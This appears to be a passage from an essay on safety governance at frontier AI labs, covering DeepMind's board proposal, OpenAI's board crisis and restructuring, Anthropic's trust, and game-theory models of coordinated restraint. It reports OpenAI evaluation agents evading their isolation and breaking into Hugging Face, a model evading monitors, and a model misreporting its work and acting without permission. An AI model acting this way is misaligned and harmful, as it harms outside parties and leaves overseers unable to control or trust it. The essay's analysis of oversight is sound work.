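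Insiders told bdnews24 (2025) that he had worked against some projects that might have brought Alphabet new revenue or helped it in the AI race. Around 2019 he declined an offer from OpenAI to set up a joint venture on advanced AI. He also gave low priority to a DeepMind project on financial trading, which had led to exploratory talks with the asset manager BlackRock before the project disbanded. These examples show that he had real control over what DeepMind worked on, but not that he could stop Google from doing something its management badly wanted.

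Military work is a harder test, because DeepMind had made a ban on it a condition of its sale to Google. For a few years Google's policy moved towards that condition. ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* recounts that, after thousands of employees signed a petition, Google decided in 2018 not to continue Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google then adopted AI principles that ruled out developing weapons, according to NDTV's *Google launches global council to advise on AI and tech ethics*.

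In February 2025 Google removed from those principles its pledges to avoid weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the company's blog post about the revision, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The Pentagon deal followed in April 2026. Alex Turner, who resigned, says he tried and failed to prevent it. Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, describes the deal as allowing essentially any use the government wants, including autonomous weapons, and calls it a cautionary tale about the promise of 2014, though he is a critic summarising another critic. Still, Google made the deal even though Hassabis, who had insisted on the military exclusion in 2014, was part of its leadership throughout.

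A 3-3-3 board might still have approved the deal. If DeepMind's three members had agreed with the 2025 post, they and Alphabet's three could have approved military sales by six votes to three. Hassabis might have taken a different position as the head of an independent company, or he may have changed his mind about national security. The board would at least have required both companies to make their case to three people whom neither employed.

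Hassabis's own position also changed in August 2026, when he moved from chief executive to chairman. He told staff he wanted time for "the big picture" and to influence what was to come, according to Axios. The move may have been entirely his own choice, and his new post as Alphabet's chief scientist could give him a wider audience within the group. But he handed over daily operations, and with them the most direct means of delaying a model. In his memo about the change, Pichai called for Google to accelerate its work. Axios reported that some employees thought DeepMind had lost further influence because Hassabis's successor is only a senior vice president.

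News broke later that month that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports fears inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Its members will now work alongside people whose job is to defend the company's interests in public, though the fears may prove exaggerated and the team might gain influence over the rest of Google from its new position. Under a 3-3-3 board whose reserved matters covered such a move, Google would have needed five votes to make it.

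## Have safety boards at other AI companies held when tested?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a separate body the kind of legal power that DeepMind's founders could not get from Google. OpenAI's body has had the more troubled history, which began with a dispute over who would control its board.

### Musk's four seats

In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with about 50 staff, and its founders wanted to add a for-profit company. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman told a court in 2026 that this was the only way to raise enough money. The founders' published emails show that Musk was open to a for-profit but wanted initial control of it. He proposed that the first investors, mostly himself, appoint four of the seven directors, leaving three seats for Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. He expected to lose this majority quickly because the board would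 grow to twelve or more.

That September, Brockman and Sutskever replied that the plan would let Musk become a dictator over AGI if he chose to, and that he had worried about Hassabis gaining the same position. Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He left in February 2018, telling staff he had a conflict of interest because Tesla would be hiring from the same pool of researchers, as Lopatto and Field noted in their coverage of the 2026 trial for The Verge.

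Altman's testimony makes Musk's demands sound worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman claimed Musk had suggested control of OpenAI might pass to his children and had repeatedly tried to have Tesla absorb the lab. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, and each side accused the other of wanting control. But the emails were written during the original quarrel, and they support Altman's main point.

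OpenAI had no independent safety board in 2017, so the founders' quarrel that year tested only their power over each other. Musk could withdraw his money, but the others could do the research, and they later found a richer backer in Microsoft, which supplied more than 90 percent of OpenAI's initial investment. In return, Microsoft got the right to approve some transactions but no majority on the board, according to testimony that Lopatto and Field reported.

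### Five days in November 2023

By 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority over the for-profit company. Investors could not elect or remove the board's members, and the board could dismiss the chief executive without consulting anyone. On 17 November, four of the six directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman, saying publicly that he had not been consistently candid with the board.

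More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, since investors had been about to buy staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

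The directors gave way on Altman's dismissal because the company would otherwise have had hardly any staff. No court or shareholder vote overturned their decision. Even Rosie Campbell, a former employee who later criticised OpenAI's safety practices in court, testified that at the time she had thought Altman's return was the best way to keep the company from disintegrating.

Unlike DeepMind's founders when they planned to walk out, OpenAI's staff had a job offer from a company with plenty of computing power and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Their threat to leave was far more believable, and the board they threatened had no money of its own to keep them.

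The directors may have had a better case than they made in public. At the trial, Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, a governance expert who testified for Musk, said a board could not accept such conduct. He was assuming the lawyer's facts were true. Campbell's evidence also concerned a safety review, by an internal group called the Deployment Safety Board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model was very dangerous, but wanted the company to get used to following its own procedures before models became more powerful.

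If the directors had set out charges like these in November 2023, some employees might not have signed the letter, so the board lost partly because it prepared poorly. But a board that has to win over nearly all the staff within a weekend has much less power than its legal documents suggest.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI rebuilt its safety oversight in stages. In May 2024 it formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman and could only make recommendations to the board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. That September it became an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder reported that the committee, together with the full board, could now delay a release.

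The larger change came in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because state attorneys general supervise charities. The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics, has checked each one. The group regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, so its findings in OpenAI's favour are especially useful.

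The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Its special Class N stock also gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company cannot change its mission, merge or sell material assets without the foundation's written approval. The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or of the mission.

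On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of stockholders. This removes the usual conflict between blocking a profitable release and a director's duty to shareholders. Kolter's committee now belongs to the foundation and can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release.

Although the foundation and the company are separate institutions, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board in early September 2026. Kolter was the only exception. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Altman and several heads of companies that are OpenAI customers. It found no sign that the foundation had staff to help the committee, whose members are all part-time. OpenAI has not published the contract that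 gives the committee its right of approval or explained which decisions count as safety and security.

OpenAI has since filled one of the gaps. The attorneys general had required that a second director sit only on the foundation's board by late October 2026. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He joined Kolter's committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, which appears to meet the condition. The choice suggests that OpenAI did not want a docile committee. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, Christiano has said that the industry, OpenAI included, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable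 level.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence so far that a safety board at a frontier lab can hold when tested. But he did not say which models the committee had delayed or for how long. The company may have complied because it respected the committee, or because the delays were short and did it little harm.

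Musk's lawsuit could have undone the arrangement, since he asked the court to unwind the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he would appeal.

### Anthropic's untried trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's directors. They also choose their own successors, so a chief executive cannot pack the trust as he might an ordinary board. According to Anthropic (2026), recent trustees include Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

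Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026 and later stepped down to work for Anthropic, the company announced. He may well do more good there, but a trustee who hopes for a job with Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with management. A ban on joining the company for a few years after leaving the trust would deal with this, though it would also deter some good candidates.

A more serious limit is that, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust by voting together. If he is right, the trust constrains outside investors more than the people who run and staff the company. A similar alliance defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023 by threatening to resign, whereas Anthropic's insiders could use their votes.

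There is no public record of the trust removing a director or electing one whom management opposed. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 could have tested the trust if management had wanted to give way, but management held its position, so the trustees had nothing to overrule. The trustees did not object publicly when the company loosened its policy on pausing that February. The trust had a modest success in November, when it kept its special share, with the founders' support, as Anthropic went public, so new investors bought stock knowing that they could not elect most of the board.

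### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's new arrangement faced its most serious test nine months after the restructuring, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models also compromised parts of the company's own research systems, and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

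Two months earlier, on 12 May, about 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, had begun exchanging messages on an improvised board, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it, which wiped the message board, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in a weekend attack on Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code.

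OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after about a week, when Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI has admitted that its system for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on these evaluations. It wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

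Kolter's committee can halt a release, but this case involved an internal test. Employees decided, in the course of their work, whether to stop the test and how soon to restart it. The committee also oversees safety in development, so it might have stepped in if someone had told it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had. A committee of part-time directors without staff depends on management to report problems, and in June the responders did not think this one serious enough to stop the test.

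The committee became more visible after the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a review involving outside advisers, "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". The company also began briefing the committee regularly on its new security controls, according to SecurityBrief.

### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately after the incident. It then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

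OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions great cost and delays to research, and estimates that the new monitoring needs extra computing equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing it monitors. OpenAI also told its safety, security and research teams to pause any activity that triggers the most serious alert if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That rule might have done more in June than a board vote, because it applies to the people who see the warning first.

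Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal group of company leaders normally recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and Kolter's committee oversees the decisions. In the August post, OpenAI uses "we" throughout and does not credit the board or the committee with the pause. It was just as vague about who decided to restart the large run and who judged its next model, GPT-6 Astra, safe enough to release. Management most likely made these decisions and told the committee about them. The committee may have pressed for them in private, and it would be odd if nobody had consulted it, since it has a right of approval.

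The framework itself had some influence. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI therefore slowed its work on Astra.

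OpenAI had also meant to specify the safeguards a Critical model would need before it built one, but had not done so. The company was therefore deciding how much protection was enough while it waited to continue. It restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its permitted limits better than its predecessor but is harder to monitor, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. An independent committee might reasonably have accepted that trade-off, but the public cannot tell whether Kolter's committee debated it.

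OpenAI's management was under a lot of pressure by then. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that executives at other AI companies were demanding details of the attack, and several prominent safety experts had signed a public letter about the pace of development. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. That denial is hard to take at face value, because OpenAI's post of the same day lists the incident first of the two developments that led to the safeguards.

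The government seems to have had less to do with OpenAI's decision to delay Astra. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own published safety framework. But OpenAI had published a separate, weaker framework to comply with that law, and in Not For Private Gain's reading, that framework contains no promise to stop developing a Critical model. OpenAI may have worried less about the fine than about the attorneys general who had negotiated with it a year earlier.

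Anthropic's pauses look like management decisions too. The company paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Amodei made the length of November's delay depend on when he was satisfied. The trust could have replaced directors who disagreed with him, but there is no sign that any disagreed.

### The release OpenAI gave up

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the model it had launched that month. The new version was better at writing and at finishing long tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained this to The Wall Street Journal. *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία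 νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Reporter.gr's article on the interview, says the company made the decision after internal tests and does not mention Kolter's committee.

OpenAI dropped a finished model a day before the annual developers' conference, which must have been awkward and suggests that the safety staff had real influence. But the commercial loss was probably bearable. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson said that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Customers might also have complained about a model that misreported its own work. Giving up GPT-6 Astra itself would have been harder, after what OpenAI called years of research.

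OpenAI had other reasons for caution that week. It had just halted training of some of its most advanced models after further security problems. Altman had also endorsed a call from Anthropic's leaders for developers to slow down, which would have looked insincere if OpenAI had then released a model that scored worse than its predecessor on honesty.

### When the staff agree with the board

In 2026, the people who could stop a model mostly agreed that it should be stopped. The only open conflict between a safety-minded board and a chief executive took place in 2023, and the board lost even though the law was on its side. One case is weak evidence, especially when the directors explained themselves so badly, but nothing since then contradicts it. No board or trust at a frontier lab is publicly known to have blocked an important model against management's wishes.

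Staff may not always take management's side. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, head of the media company Every, as saying that many researchers at the labs were themselves worried after the Hugging Face attack. If Kolter's committee had ordered a halt that August and management had refused, some of the employees who might have resigned over a halt in 2023 could have resigned over the refusal. A board can improve its chances by publishing its reasons early and having its own staff, who hear about problems before the chief executive decides how to present them.

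Investors may be harder to win over. OpenAI's finance chief has told employees that it will be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's stock and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. Even if they do, a long halt will be harder than a two-week halt in August for a company that regularly sells shares to pay for computing.

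The 3-3-3 board would have faced the same dependence. If its independent members had voted with DeepMind against Alphabet, the researchers would have supported them, and the main risk would have been to the budget. But if they had sided with Alphabet to stop something that DeepMind's own scientists wanted to build, they would have been in much the same position as OpenAI's directors in November 2023.

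## Is agreement between rival labs harder than agreement inside one company?

Mallaby infers that competitors in several countries would find it harder to agree than DeepMind and Google did. Rivals do face difficulties that DeepMind and Google did not. But DeepMind was asking for something unusually hard to get, and labs that want common safeguards don't have to ask one another for the same thing.

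### What rival labs lack

DeepMind needed the consent of one owner, whereas an agreement among the five big American developers needs five signatures, and any company that stays out can take customers from those that sign. If each company had an 80 percent chance of accepting a particular text and decided independently, all five would accept it only about a third of the time. In practice companies watch one another, so an early signature or refusal might lead others to do the same.

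Rivals also have no common owner. When DeepMind and Google's product managers disagreed, Page could in principle have settled the matter with an order, but nobody can give an order to both OpenAI and Anthropic. The big technology companies own parts of several labs. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27 percent. Google's stake in Anthropic may soften their rivalry, because Google earns a little money even when it loses a customer to Anthropic, but it doesn't let Google force Anthropic's founders to sign an agreement.

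Having a common owner did little to help DeepMind, though, because the owner refused. Once Pichai ran both Alphabet and Google, the founders had nobody above him to appeal to. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company that can impose an agreement on them or block one.

Trust is scarcer between rivals. Several of these companies exist because their founders did not want to leave AI to one of the others. Musk helped start OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind and later sued OpenAI. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more safety-focused alternative, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Google and DeepMind quarrelled, but Google funded DeepMind and could find out what its researchers were doing, whereas OpenAI has to guess what Anthropic is training. Alphabet could also make a deal with its own subsidiary with little concern about competition law, while an agreement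 between rivals to slow down can look like a restriction of output, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

### What DeepMind was asking for

The deal would have been much worse for Google than any a lab would have to accept from a competitor. Alphabet would have paid for DeepMind's research while giving up control of it, in return for keeping the goodwill of researchers it already employed.

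Two rival labs can offer each other the same concession. If OpenAI and Anthropic each hold back a model for six weeks, both lose some revenue, but neither falls behind the other, and each faces less risk from the other's model. Neither could get that protection by slowing down alone. DeepMind had no similar concession to offer Google, because it had no power over Google's own products to give up.

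Rival labs can also compromise more easily on restraint than on control, because a delay can be any length and the parties can extend it or let it lapse. The independent members of the 3-3-3 board either could overrule Alphabet or could not, and the arrangement was meant to last. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on later models, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Labs that could not agree on 90 days might agree to try 14. Hassabis also starts small in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, with a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a model's release.

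Rival labs can also ask a government to enforce their agreement. Legislatures often impose the same safety rule on every company in an industry, whereas it is hard to imagine Parliament or Congress passing a law to make Google give up control of DeepMind. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to slow frontier AI development because it also covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. Under such a law, the labs would not all have to sign an agreement, and they would need to trust one another much less.

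The labs would have to trust the regulator instead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, appealed to critics of the idea when he complained that Amodei says plenty about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. A government would also have to be willing to regulate. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

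If labs had to give a shared board the final say over their releases, each would be in Google's position, paying for a valuable technology and letting outsiders decide what to do with it. Mallaby's pessimism seems justified for that kind of agreement. Labs would give up much less under a rule that everyone waits 30 days, so the failure of DeepMind's 3-3-3 board is weak evidence about whether rivals would accept one.

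### When restraint pays

Whether two labs would keep such a rule depends partly on how much each expects to lose in a disaster. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

Two labs are deciding whether to proceed with a risky model or hold it back. Each lab that proceeds adds a 5 percent chance of a disaster, which would cost each of them an amount L, whoever caused it. If both proceed, they earn 50 each. If both restrain themselves, they earn 45 each. A lab that proceeds alone earns 65, partly by taking customers from the other, which earns only 20. Subtracting the expected cost of a disaster from these earnings gives what each outcome is worth to a lab:

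| Outcome for one lab | Value | L = 200 | L = 500 | L = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| It proceeds alone | 65 − 0.05L | 55 | 40 | 30 |
| It restrains alone | 20 − 0.05L | 10 | −5 | −15 |
| Both proceed | 50 − 0.10L | 30 | 0 | −20 |

If L is above 50, both labs gain from joint restraint, because the 45 each gets from it is more than the 50 − 0.10L each gets when both go ahead. If L is below 50, both do better by going ahead, so they have no reason to agree to restraint.

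When L is between 50 and 400, however, each lab does better by proceeding, whatever the other does. At L = 200, a lab that expects its rival to hold back earns 55 by proceeding and 45 by holding back. If it expects its rival to proceed, it earns 30 by proceeding and 10 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs proceed and earn 30 each, though each would earn 45 if both held back.

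When L is between 400 and 600, the labs are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. At L = 500, a lab that trusts its rival gets 45 by holding back and 40 by proceeding. A lab that doesn't trust its rival gets −5 by holding back and 0 by proceeding, so it proceeds. Above 600, holding back is better whatever the other lab does, so neither needs an agreement.

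L includes only what the lab would lose. A lab that caused a disaster might lose fairly little even if the harm to strangers was enormous, especially if nobody could prove who caused it. A lab also can't pay more than it owns. The labs could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma over a risk that the public would never accept. Liability law can help by making the lab pay for more of the harm, which raises L.

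A third developer can make an agreement between two labs collapse. Suppose L is 500 and the two labs have agreed to hold back, but an outsider takes 10 from each lab that holds back and nothing from one that proceeds. Each lab now gets 35 if both hold back. A lab that breaks the agreement still gets 40, so it has a reason to break it even if it trusts the other completely, and the deal collapses. The outsider can cause this without intending to, just by continuing to sell while the others wait.

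In this example the deal holds if the outsider takes less than 5 from each restraining lab. A government could also preserve it with a fine of more than 5 on any lab that proceeds, since cheating would then yield less than 35. The fine only has to offset the advantage of cheating, which is much smaller than the loss from a disaster. This argument for state enforcement has no counterpart in the DeepMind case.

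### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how much safety competing teams would give up without an agreement to restrain them. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

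A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely with no benefit to the team. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

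With full enmity and μ = 1, the formula gives a 50 percent risk for two teams and an 80 percent risk for five. A larger μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

The more surprising result is about information. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

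| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In a model of a race between AI teams, when every team's capability is public, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), the leading team takes a 70 percent risk of disaster if its lead is 0.3 and no risk if its lead is 1. The risk is lower when capabilities are unknown, because teams can't tell when the race is close.

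Today's labs resemble the teams with public information, because they publish test scores and customers can compare their models within hours of release. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks that the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another, and that Chinese models usually trail them by no more than six to twelve months.

The model is too simple for the table to serve as a forecast. It assumes a single race with a finish line, in which only the winner's precautions matter, but the AI disasters people worry about could come from a lab in third place. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down. Readers in a LessWrong thread called *ai arms race* pointed out that a system may need to be safe in some respects just to work well, and one suggested adding a government regulator. Teams in the model also cannot make deals, although the paper recommends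 agreements, shared projects and mergers, all of which would lower enmity or the number of teams.

The paper's result about information is still useful to anyone designing an agreement, because it concerns how capable rivals are, while labs that want to check on one another need to know whether the others are keeping the rules. An inspector who confirmed that a rival had carried out its safety tests, without revealing how good its new model was, would reassure the other labs without encouraging them to race. This may be difficult, since test results reveal a lot about both compliance and capability. Keeping more secrets isn't an easy alternative, because secrecy also makes trust harder to build, as the paper acknowledges.

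### What would make labs cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines what might change these incentives. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper counts a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, so cooperating companies can still compete hard over everything else.

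A company compares two gambles. If it cooperates, it gets a when the other company does the same and b when it doesn't. If it defects, it gets c when the other cooperates and d when both defect. With p as its estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate, it should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Cooperation therefore becomes more likely when companies trust one another more, gain more from joint restraint, lose less if a rival lets them down, gain less from cheating, and expect a worse result if everyone cheats. In the illustration with L = 500, the formula gives a threshold of 50 percent, so each lab holds back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. It would need to be more than 75 percent confident at L = 450, but only more than 25 percent confident at L = 550. Persuading a lab that a disaster would hurt it more can thus have the same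 effect as persuading it that its rival is honest.

Drug companies have strong reasons to hurry, but they don't routinely abandon safety tests to beat their competitors to market. Part of the reason, Askell and colleagues argue, is that regulation, liability and the market have made unsafe products costly in older industries, so companies compete above a minimum standard that most people can accept. AI developers faced little of this pressure in 2019, and customers had trouble judging for themselves whether a complicated model was safe.

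The paper presents repeated dealings as more promising than *Racing to the Precipice* does. Labs that expect to deal with each other again can reward restraint and punish cheating, so a prisoner's dilemma can start to resemble an assurance game. Small steps then have some value, because a lab that keeps a 14-day rule gives its rivals a reason to believe it would keep a longer one.

But repetition helps only if there is time for it. The paper warned that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once, and Amodei now says that AI is speeding up its own development. If one lab could gain a decisive lead within months, the threat of retaliation next year would not deter it much. It would be better for the labs to build trust before then, though it is already rather late.

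Mistakes are another problem, which the paper acknowledges its simple model leaves out. A company may break an agreement without meaning to, or its rivals may disagree about whether it has. For instance, OpenAI did not set out to attack Hugging Face. If a common rule on testing had applied, its competitors would have had to decide whether it had cheated or had an accident. Such a rule might not last a year if it treated every accident as cheating, but it would be easy to abuse if it excused them all.

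### The calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a lab's promises can change as competition increases. The policy requires extra safeguards as models reach certain levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. It used to include an unconditional pledge to pause development if the safeguards were not ready, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

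This is close to how the leading team behaves in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a bigger lead allows more caution. It is also understandable, because a lab that pauses whatever its rivals do risks being the only one to hold back, which is a bad position in the illustration unless L is above 600. But the new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, not on whether its rivals are also holding back. A competitor could release Anthropic from its promise by catching up. A promise to pause if its rivals did would have given them more reason to cooperate.

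The calls for joint restraint came later in the year. In July, AI company employees published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei adopted the phrase and linked to the letter in September. Support from staff matters because they can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 after its directors fired Sam Altman.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains why he changed his mind about slowing down. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now considers current models very useful for that research. He is also worried by AI's growing role in building its successors and by the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions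 of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) fairly objects that he does not explain how he reached this prediction.

His plan separates what Anthropic would do alone from what it would do only with others. Anthropic promised at once to admit embedded outside evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Limits on the pace of progress would require coordination among labs in democratic countries, and later an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also urged companies to start setting voluntary standards while they waited for laws. We would expect a lab in an assurance game to take this position, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same thing, since it too would like its rivals to slow down. The lab's later actions are better evidence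 of which game it is in.

Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This is a large reservation because labs could still use ever more capable models internally, where the Hugging Face attack began. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* doesn't count either man's statement as a full endorsement of the plan. Hassabis also expressed support. In July he had suggested that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the situation became serious enough.

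Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed that coordination was needed. In his post, quoted at length in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), he argued that trust and alignment would become selling points, because users will avoid agents that don't follow their instructions and companies are liable for harm their systems cause. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. He also said Meta had committed most of its computing to products for people instead of self-improving AI, and that other labs could do the same.

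In terms of the illustration, Zuckerberg thinks a lab does better by showing restraint, whatever the other lab does. The Muse delay is evidence that this is sometimes true. But customers mostly care whether an agent serves them, and they have less reason to punish harm to strangers. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which had not chosen an unsafe product as a customer. The attack happened during an internal test, before the unreleased model had any customers to lose. OpenAI then paused some of its work at considerable cost, so reputation and fear of legal trouble had some effect, but only after the attack.

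Amodei agrees with Zuckerberg that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is a public example of one lab matching another. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but suspects that some candidates give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear.

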